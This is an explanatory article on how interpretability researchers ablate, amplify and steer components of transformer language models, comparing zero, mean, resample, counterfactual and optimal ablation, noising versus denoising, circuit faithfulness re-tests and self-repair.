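# Ablation, amplification and activation steering: how to choose an intervention on a neural network circuit

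## Circuits, directions and the three ways of intervening on them

Ablation, amplification and activation steering change a neural network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, and leave its trained weights unchanged. Researchers use these techniques once they have some idea which parts of the network produce a behaviour. Ablation removes a part's contribution, amplification multiplies it, and activation steering adds a signal or holds one at a chosen value. The techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Most of this research concerns transformer language models.

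### From tokens to a logit gap

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. At each position the model keeps a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a layer affects later layers only through what it adds. A layer is said to "read" from the stream when it takes its input from it, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its output.

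Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. One calculation in a head determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that letting each head add its own output to the stream independently is mathematically the same as the usual textbook presentation, which joins the heads of a layer into one block. This is why it makes sense to remove or scale a single head. Each neuron in the MLP block has two sets of weights. The first determines which states of the stream activate the neuron, and the second is the vector it adds to the stream, in proportion to how active it is. A head, an MLP block or a single neuron can each count as a component, meaning a part that researchers can intervene on separately.

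After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns the final state of the stream into scores, or logits, one per token. A further formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. To study one behaviour, researchers seldom need all of these numbers. They take the logit gap:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is a token that expresses the behaviour and y⁻ is one that expresses its opposite. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The gap is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both scores equally, such as one that makes all names more likely because a name should come next.

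The gap suits transformers because the stream is a sum of outputs and the unembedding is linear, so the gap is also a sum, with one term for what each component writes directly. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation makes this only approximately true, and most analyses ignore it.) A component can easily add 1 to the gap, but not multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by a fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They also advise looking at the two scores separately, because the gap can grow when an intervention has damaged the network and lowered the wrong answer's score. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tracked the gap across six models and 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions.

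### What it means to identify a circuit

Attention heads and MLP blocks form a graph in which two components are connected if one uses the other's output. A circuit is a small part of that graph, proposed as the cause of a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that, when run alone, does the task nearly as well as the whole model or at least keeps a large share of its performance. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

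Much of the search for circuits relies on activation patching, which replaces an activation on one input with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run it on "The Louvre is in", save the output of one component, and insert that output while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component handles something that differs between the two prompts. Patching a component that only signals that a place name should follow doesn't have this effect, because both prompts need one. Researchers found the first circuits by patching components by hand, one at a time. An automated method called ACDC starts from the whole graph and deletes the connections whose removal changes the output least, and faster methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients.

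A search of this kind finds one circuit for a task, but there may be others. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the model must predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They kept the task fixed, varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five open Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. Yet the connections specific to one frequency band also helped in the others, and a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. Even repeated searches under the same condition returned different circuits.

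The result also depends on how researchers run the check. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just those the search picked out. In the same experiments, this looser check inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a circuit as sufficient to reproduce a behaviour "under specified interventions", so a claim that doesn't specify the interventions is incomplete.

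### Directions

Components are places where computation happens. Their outputs can also be described as movement along directions in activation space, without reference to any one component. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode properties of their input, such as sentiment, as directions, so that the state's position along a direction reflects the property and moving the state along it changes the encoded property. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all properties, from a weak one, which covers some. They argue that either version can be tested only for a specified model, layer, property and dataset. Steering needs only the weak version, and evidence for and against linearity has to be gathered separately for each behaviour.

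### The operations in one notation

Here, *a* is the output of a component, *h* is the residual stream at one layer and position, and *d* is a direction of length one. The coordinate of *h* along *d* is the dot product *h·d*.

| Intervention | Operation |
|---|---|
| Ablation | a → c, for a constant c |
| Amplification | a → αa, with α greater than 1 |
| Steering by addition | h → h + βd |
| Steering by setting | h → h + (v − h·d)d |

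The last line removes the state's existing component along *d* and replaces it with the value *v*, leaving everything at right angles to *d* unchanged.

Scaling a component's output by α = 0 is the same as ablating it with the constant zero, so zero ablation and amplification are two settings of one operation. Setting α to 0 removes the component, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it, with 2 doubling its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) accordingly puts removal, replacement and scaling under one heading and steering by addition under another. Ablation with other constants is not a form of scaling, however. Many researchers replace a component's output with its average over a dataset, and the choice of constant can change the result.

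Setting is closer to ablation than to addition, although it is usually called steering. Setting and ablation both replace the existing value with one that does not depend on the current input. Ablation uses a value that is meant to be neutral, whereas setting uses one that the experimenter picks because it expresses the behaviour.

### One component, two prompts

A small example shows how much these operations can differ. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever a logit gap is positive. Component A contributes 3 to the gap on prompt P and 0 on prompt Q, and the rest of the network contributes −1 on both. A writes along the direction *d*, and no later component's output depends on A.

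| | Baseline | Zero ablation | Doubling | Adding 3 | Setting A to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on P | 2 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap on Q | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

On P alone, doubling and adding can't be told apart, since both take the gap to 5, and setting has no effect because A was already writing 3. On prompt Q, A writes 0, so doubling changes nothing and the behaviour stays absent, while adding and setting both produce it.

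Zero ablation and amplification only scale what component A already writes, so they cannot supply a missing signal. If A contributes *a* to the gap, zero ablation changes the gap by −*a* and amplification changes it by (α − 1)*a*, and both changes are zero when *a* is zero. Addition and setting can supply a missing signal. Addition changes the gap by β on every prompt, including those where no change is wanted. Setting changes it by *v* − *a*, which is largest where the signal is missing and zero where the signal already has the chosen strength.

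Amplification is hardly more useful when A's contribution is small than when it is zero. If A wrote 0.1 on Q, raising its contribution to 3 would require α = 30, and the same factor on P would make A write 90. No choice of α solves this problem for an experimenter who needs one setting for all prompts.

As the Q row shows, someone who ablated A only on prompts like Q would see no effect and might rule it out, although the behaviour on P depends entirely on A.

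### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting its signal produces the behaviour where it was missing. Heimersheim and Nanda test these properties by patching activations between runs on a clean prompt, where the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt, where it does not. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which they call noising, tests necessity. Copying in the other direction, called denoising, tests sufficiency.

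In the example above, A passes both tests. Removing it on P turns a gap of 2 into −1, and inserting its signal on Q turns −1 into 2. The two tests can also disagree. If a second component B also writes 3 on P and 0 on Q, the gap on P is 5. Removing A only lowers it to 2, so the behaviour survives, and inserting A's signal alone on Q still gives 2. A is now sufficient but not necessary. If the rest of the network then contributes −5 instead of −1, the gap on P is 1, and removing either component lowers it to −2. Inserting A's signal alone on Q also gives −2, so A is now necessary but not sufficient. A's own output is the same in all three cases, and only the other contributions to the gap change.

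Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two arrangements as logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so removing them one at a time reveals neither. Inserting components one at a time fails to reveal those in an AND gate, because the behaviour needs both. Trained networks contain versions of each gate, including backup heads that take over when another head is disabled.

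Their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows another pitfall. An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so inserting that value restores the behaviour without the head. A successful insertion late in the network therefore provides little evidence about what has to happen earlier.

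Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter standard for calling a component "necessary". A patching experiment typically reports an average over many prompts, whereas necessity in their sense concerns what the model would have output on one particular prompt had the component been different. Such a claim requires researchers to state what stays fixed when the component changes. They can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt, but it is harder to decide what else may change in response and which value should replace the component. A claim of necessity should therefore specify its prompts and replacement value. Joshi and colleagues regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards the stronger claim.

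### Testing an explanation and changing behaviour

People intervene on a network either to test an explanation, for instance that A produces the behaviour on P, or to change what the model does, by whatever method works. Zhang and colleagues observe that an ablation is the same operation whether it is meant to diagnose a cause or to suppress a behaviour. But the purpose determines what counts as success, and often which intervention to choose.

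To test whether the network relies on A when it processes prompt P, we can remove A and see whether the gap falls. Adding 3 on P would prove very little, since it raises the gap by 3 whether or not A contributed to the original result. Ablation and amplification can't produce the behaviour on prompt Q, because A is inactive there, so the options are adding to A's activation or setting it to a chosen value. If one of those works, it doesn't show how the network normally handles Q, because the signal came from outside the network.

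Zhao makes the same point about steering in general, arguing that a direction can be sufficient in a given context even though the intervention bypasses the computation that normally produces the signal. Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for a vector that reliably makes a model more polite. Claiming that the model itself computes with a politeness variable requires further evidence, such as the same vector working on quite different text and affecting little else. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as asserting more than the method had established, which they attribute to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

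One can care only about the second purpose. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability research should choose measurable tasks connected to an ultimate goal and judge itself by results on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested prompts is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if it rules out other internal explanations that fit the same results but fail on other prompts. This objection is much stronger when the test prompts do not closely resemble the ones on which the model will be used. An engineer who had tried doubling A only on prompts like P would have seen it succeed every time, and would have needed to know when A writes anything to foresee the failure on Q.

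## Ablation: what to put in place of a removed component

Ablating a component requires choosing a replacement for its output, because later layers still take the residual stream sum as input. Leaving the output out is the same as adding zero. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that affect the outcome but that researchers often leave implicit.

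In the table, *a*(*x*) is the component's output on prompt *x*, and *D* is a dataset of prompts.

| Method | Replacement for *a*(*x*) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens without anything this component writes? |
| Mean ablation | the average of *a*(*x*′) over the prompts *x*′ in *D* | What happens without the part of its output that varies across *D*? |
| Resample ablation | *a*(*x*′), for a random prompt *x*′ from *D* | What happens if the component responds to some other prompt? |
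| Counterfactual ablation | *a*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is a matched version of *x* | Does the component handle the one thing that differs between the two prompts? |
| Optimal ablation | *a*\*, the constant with the lowest expected loss on *D* | How well could the network do with no information from this component? |

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero ablation needs no dataset or second prompt, and it is the closest of the five to deletion. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that adding zero to the residual stream is equivalent to removing the component, whereas mean ablation turns the component into a fixed bias.

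Zero is seldom a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a component writes 9 on some prompts and 11 on others. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with a value near 10 always present. Zero ablation also removes the 10, so those layers receive a total that never occurred in training. Some of the resulting damage comes from this unfamiliar state, which is a risk with any intervention, and would occur even if the component had carried no information.

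García-Carrasco and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses. They looked for the smallest part of the network that could still complete three-letter acronyms. Their method starts at the last layer, ablates one component at a time, and permanently removes those whose ablation barely changes the predictions. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they could shrink it by 33% and keep 100% accuracy, leaving two attention heads and all the MLP blocks.

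But "mean ablation" isn't a definite operation until the researcher specifies the dataset *D*. Component A in the earlier example wrote 3 on prompt P and 0 on prompt Q, and the logit gap on P was 2. If *D* contains only prompts like P, the mean is 3, and ablating A on P changes nothing. If *D* contains only prompts like Q, the mean is 0 and the gap falls to −1. With an equal mix, the mean is 1.5 and the gap is 0.5, so the model still shows the behaviour by a small margin. A researcher could report any of these results as the effect of mean-ablating A. In general, the mean preserves whatever the prompts in *D* have in common.

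Papers that use mean ablation average activations over different kinds of data. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, average over altered versions of the task's prompts, separately at each token position. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) averages over the last token of grammatical sentences.

A resampled value is one the component really produces on some prompt, whereas the component may never produce its mean value. For example, the component that writes 9 or 11 never writes 10. But resampling also brings in information from another prompt. If we resample A on prompt P from the equal mix, the gap is 2 half the time and −1 the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as under mean ablation, but the behaviour now disappears in half the runs instead of none. The averages agree only because the example is a plain sum, and in a real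 network they can differ too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated points on one scale of signal strength.

### Matched counterfactual prompts

Counterfactual ablation is activation patching with a second prompt chosen to keep most of the original but change the fact under study. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in the Colosseum example, using an Italian translation as the second prompt locates the parts of the model that track the prompt's language rather than the landmark.

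Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) base all the evaluations in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on counterfactual values, partly because components then take only values they would actually produce. They add that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the altered prompt replaces one of the original names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

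Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, raise two objections to replacing a component's activation with its value on a matched prompt. First, matched prompts usually have to line up token by token, and researchers have to write new ones for each task, which may be impossible for a broad behaviour. Second, the replacement still depends on the original prompt, so it may carry information that the ablation was meant to remove. Li and Janson call this partial ablation, and use "total ablation" for replacements that don't depend on the input, such as zero, a mean or a random draw.

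### Removing one direction

The methods so far replace everything that a component writes. Directional ablation instead removes one direction *d*, of length one, from the residual stream:

h → h − (h·d)d

This sets the state's coordinate along *d* to zero. If *h* is (2, 1) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Both entries change, but the part of the state at right angles to *d* stays the same. This is the setting operation from the first section, with *v* = 0.

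Directional ablation removes a signal regardless of which components wrote it, which is useful when many heads contribute to the same property. But it acts only where the experimenter applies it, so a later component can write along *d* again.

Zero isn't a neutral value for a direction either. If the state's coordinate along a direction d is usually near 5, setting it to 0 produces an unusual state. The counterpart of mean ablation sets the coordinate to its average value, using h → h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where μ is the average state. Li and Janson used this method to check whether two methods of reading predictions from intermediate layers relied on the same directions as the network itself.

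### Two circuits for one sentence

Researchers have most often compared replacement values on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the store, for example, the model should continue "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2023.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit. The averages came from prompts with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice in these prompts, so the averages carry no information about which name should come next in the original sentence. They do preserve the information that a name should come next,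 because this is true of every prompt in the dataset. The circuit therefore only has to choose between Mary and John. Zero ablation would remove the shared information too, so to pass the test, a circuit would also need to include the parts of the network that work out that a name should come next.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that neither circuit is correct until the researcher has decided what the task is. The logit gap can hide part of the difference, because a mechanism that raises all names equally cancels out of it. The probability of "Mary" would show more of the difference here.

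They confirmed the point on Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program, which gives a correct answer to check against. One model outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The connection from the input to its attention head matters only because it carries the position of each token, and positions are the same in every prompt. Resampling therefore preserves the position information and leaves the connection out of the circuit, while zero ablation removes that information and so counts the connection as part of the circuit.

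The paper that introduced ACDC compared three search algorithms. It ran the searches with resampled values but used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth, and all three algorithms seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections, as ACDC already did, and found that all three perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

### How faithfulness scores moved in re-tests

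Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. For IOI, the usual score is the circuit's average logit gap as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the task and changed details of the test:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
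- Replacing the means with resampled values lowered it. The drop was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, including those the circuit uses, also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than taking the ratio of the two average gaps.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind each mean. The original work had used about seven per template.

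A score above 100% means that the gap in favor of the right name is larger in the isolated circuit than in the whole model, which isn't a better result than a score of 87%. This can happen if the excluded connections normally reduce the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently work against the correct answer, and warn that a circuit can appear complete because it contains half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones.

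Scores also varied widely between individual IOI prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it on few individual prompts.

The second re-test involved a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer, attention-only model. The original test resampled whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit looked considerably worse with resampled values and better with means, so its quality remains unclear.

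The largest change came in a circuit for sports facts in Pythia 2.8B, which recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit often produced the right sport when the connections outside it were replaced with mean values, but its accuracy was 0% when they were replaced with resampled values. Miller and colleagues use "resampling" for any value from a corrupted prompt, and here each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the inserted values pushed the output toward a particular wrong answer. Mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance with three options, while resampling the entire model gave 0%, the same as for the circuit.

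The test with means measured how well the circuit worked when information was missing, while the test with resampled values measured how well it worked against a competing signal, and there it failed. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs to answer. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of value.

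Mueller and colleagues include the fully ablated model in their definition of faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here *m* is the logit gap. A score of 0 now means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, whatever the replacement value. This makes low scores easier to interpret, but scores from different replacement values still aren't comparable, because the circuit's own logit gap also depends on that value.

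### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that a network could have achieved without a given component. An ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that the component carried about the prompt, and the replacement can also mislead later layers, either by making them treat the prompt as a different one or by contradicting what intact components supply. They call the second effect spoofing. Only the first reflects the component's importance, so they choose the constant that keeps the total harm as small as possible:

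a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

*M*(*x*) is the full network's prediction, and *Mₐ*(*x*) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at *a*. *L* is the loss between the two predictions, and *E* is the average over prompts in *D*. The loss gap is how much ablation raises this expected loss.

No other total ablation gives a smaller loss gap than replacing the component with the constant *a*\*. Let *g*(*a*) be the expected loss with the constant *a*, so that *g*(*a*\*) is the smallest possible value of *g*. Zero ablation gives *g*(0) and mean ablation gives *g* at the mean, so neither can have a smaller expected loss. Resampling chooses values independently of the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of *g* over those values, which can't be smaller than *g*(*a*\*) either. The argument does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends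 on the prompt.

In general there is no formula for *a*\*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula for a single unit by approximating the change in loss with a quadratic:

a\* ≈ Σ hₛaₛ / Σ hₛ − Σ gₛ / Σ hₛ

For each example *s*, *aₛ* is the unit's activation, *gₛ* the slope of the loss and *hₛ* its curvature. The first term is a mean activation that gives more weight to examples where the loss curves more sharply, and the second corrects for slope. Under this approximation, the ordinary mean is the best constant if the curvature is the same for all examples and the slopes sum to zero.

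On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP block with each method. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. All of these methods remove the same information, so any loss beyond the optimal gap is due to spoofing. By this measure, spoofing caused almost nine-tenths of the median component's loss gap under zero ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked components more like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

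They then searched for whole circuits. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The advantage over mean ablation and resampling is partly built into the definition of optimal ablation, because the method sets its constants to minimise the quantity used as the score. The definition doesn't guarantee an advantage over counterfactual ablation, so the 32% figure is better evidence.

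Under the other ablation methods, automated searches found IOI circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had worked out by hand and had loss gaps 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had a loss gap only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse than it was. However, an optimal constant, like a mean, preserves what the task's prompts have in common, so the circuit still doesn't have to work out that the next word should be a name.

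Optimal ablation makes the search for a circuit harder because the best constants depend on which connections are in the circuit. An algorithm such as ACDC, which tests one connection at a time, would have to recompute them at every step. Li and Janson wrote an algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, that learns the constants and the circuit together. Even with ordinary counterfactual values instead of optimal constants, it found an IOI circuit of 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss gap.

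### Uptake of optimal ablation, and where the choice matters less

Later researchers have adopted optimal ablation only in part, mostly in small models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. They based their pruning on Li and Janson's approach, replacing the inputs they removed with constants.

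Mueller and colleagues tested optimal ablation in their benchmark and found little benefit. They scored circuits by their distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, one search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The test isn't decisive, because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with counterfactual values, which favours circuits found that way. To save computation, the team also learned the constants separately from the circuit, rather than jointly as Li and Janson recommend. Mueller and colleagues report that optimal ablation becomes too slow as models grow.

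Zero ablation remains common and is sometimes a deliberate choice. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore uses zero ablation, interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely, and leaves optimal ablation to future work.

In several newer models, zero and mean ablation have similar effects on accuracy. Li and Subramani compared them on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks and circuits. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems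 by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests that zero and mean ablation have similar effects when average activations are near zero, because both methods then insert nearly the same value. In five models with averages very close to zero, the effects of the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The IOI and acronym experiments above both used GPT-2 Small, so their warnings about zero ablation may be too strong for some newer models. Measuring a model's average activations first is an easy way to check. However, near-zero averages don't show whether resampled or counterfactual values would have similar effects, since those values insert a signal from a different prompt.

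### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Counterfactual ablation corrupts part of a clean run, which is called noising. Denoising restores part of a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how the two methods can identify different components.

Suppose A and B feed a third component C, and only C affects the output directly. On the clean prompt A and B are both 1, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. In the AND version C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and in the OR version C is 1 if at least one input is 1.

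| Run | A | B | C if AND | C if OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same outputs because either patch leaves C with one clean input and one corrupted input. However, the noising result is compared with the clean run, and the denoising result with the corrupted run. The AND gate outputs 0 in both rows, which differs from the clean run but matches the corrupted run, so noising identifies A and denoising misses it. The OR gate outputs 1 in both rows, so denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A has no effect. The same holds for B, and patching C itself always has an effect. Noising therefore identifies A, B and C for the AND gate but only C for the OR gate, while denoising identifies only C for the AND gate and all three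 for the OR gate.

Replacing one component at a time with zero, a mean or an optimal constant can miss the inputs of an OR gate, as noising does, because these methods also remove a signal from a clean run. Backup heads make this a problem in practice. To find both inputs, researchers have to remove them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs.

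These interactions may also explain an odd result in the MIB benchmark. Patching each connection individually measures its exact effect, and for IOI in GPT-2 Small this method found an almost perfect circuit, with a distance of 0.02. In the small Qwen model, the distance was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.02 or less for faster methods that only estimate each effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together, although they also ran this slower method on fewer examples.

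The direction also matters when testing a whole circuit. Of seven well-known studies Miller and colleagues surveyed, four ablated everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and three restored the circuit's components in a corrupted run. Both tests check whether the output matches that of the full model. The second is easier to pass, because a restored component sends its clean signal to all later components, including along connections the circuit leaves out. In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring two connections is enough to recover the answer, but three have to stay intact when everything else is corrupted.

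When searching for components, Heimersheim and Nanda favour pairs of prompts that differ in one small respect, which narrows down what each component tracks and makes denoising more sensitive. When confirming a circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle and corrupting all components outside it at once.

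## Why a network can keep working after part of a circuit is removed

Ablating a component can change the output of every later component. If some of them then contribute more to the original answer, the logit gap falls by less than the ablated component was contributing, so the ablation understates that component's importance. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair. A better replacement constant doesn't prevent it, because later components still respond to the missing signal.

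Measuring self-repair takes two numbers. One is the component's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the score of the correct token. The other is how much that score really changes after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

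Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has replaced three-fifths of the head's contribution.

### Early findings

Kevin Wang and colleagues found this effect while mapping the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Three "name-mover" heads attend to the correct name, such as "Mary", and raise its score. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little made up for much of the loss. The researchers called them backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

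*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from ablating whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. The prompts tested recall of facts, such as the sport an athlete played. In the paper's examples, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

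Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. Repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They traced part of it to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less once the head is gone. Another part, possibly 30%, came from the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size:

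change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

*S* is the normalisation scaling factor before the ablation and *S*′ is the factor after it. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually shrinks the stream, so *S*/*S*′ is above 1 and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It would have fallen by 0.5 without the rescaling, so normalisation alone offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

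### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that some later parts of a network respond to a component's signal with a fixed coefficient, often a negative one, and keep applying the same coefficient when ablation removes the signal. On their account, nothing switches on after the ablation.

Testing this requires varying the signal gradually. Ahmad and colleagues asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried much of the answer. Giving these neurons their values from the opposite statement cut the logit gap by 53–57%. If a core neuron's activation is *a*₊ on the current prompt and *a*₋ on its partner, the dose λ sets it to:

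a(λ) = (a₊ + a₋)/2 + λ(a₊ − a₋)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. Any ablation that fixes the activation at some value *v* therefore has a dose too:

λ = (2v − a₊ − a₋)/(a₊ − a₋)

If a neuron has an activation of 11 on a true statement and 9 on the false version, the midpoint is 10. Zero ablation then has a dose of −20/2 = −10 on the true statement, ten times as far from the midpoint as a complete swap, and +10 on the false one. In both cases it acts like overwhelming evidence for "false" rather than removing the neuron's information.

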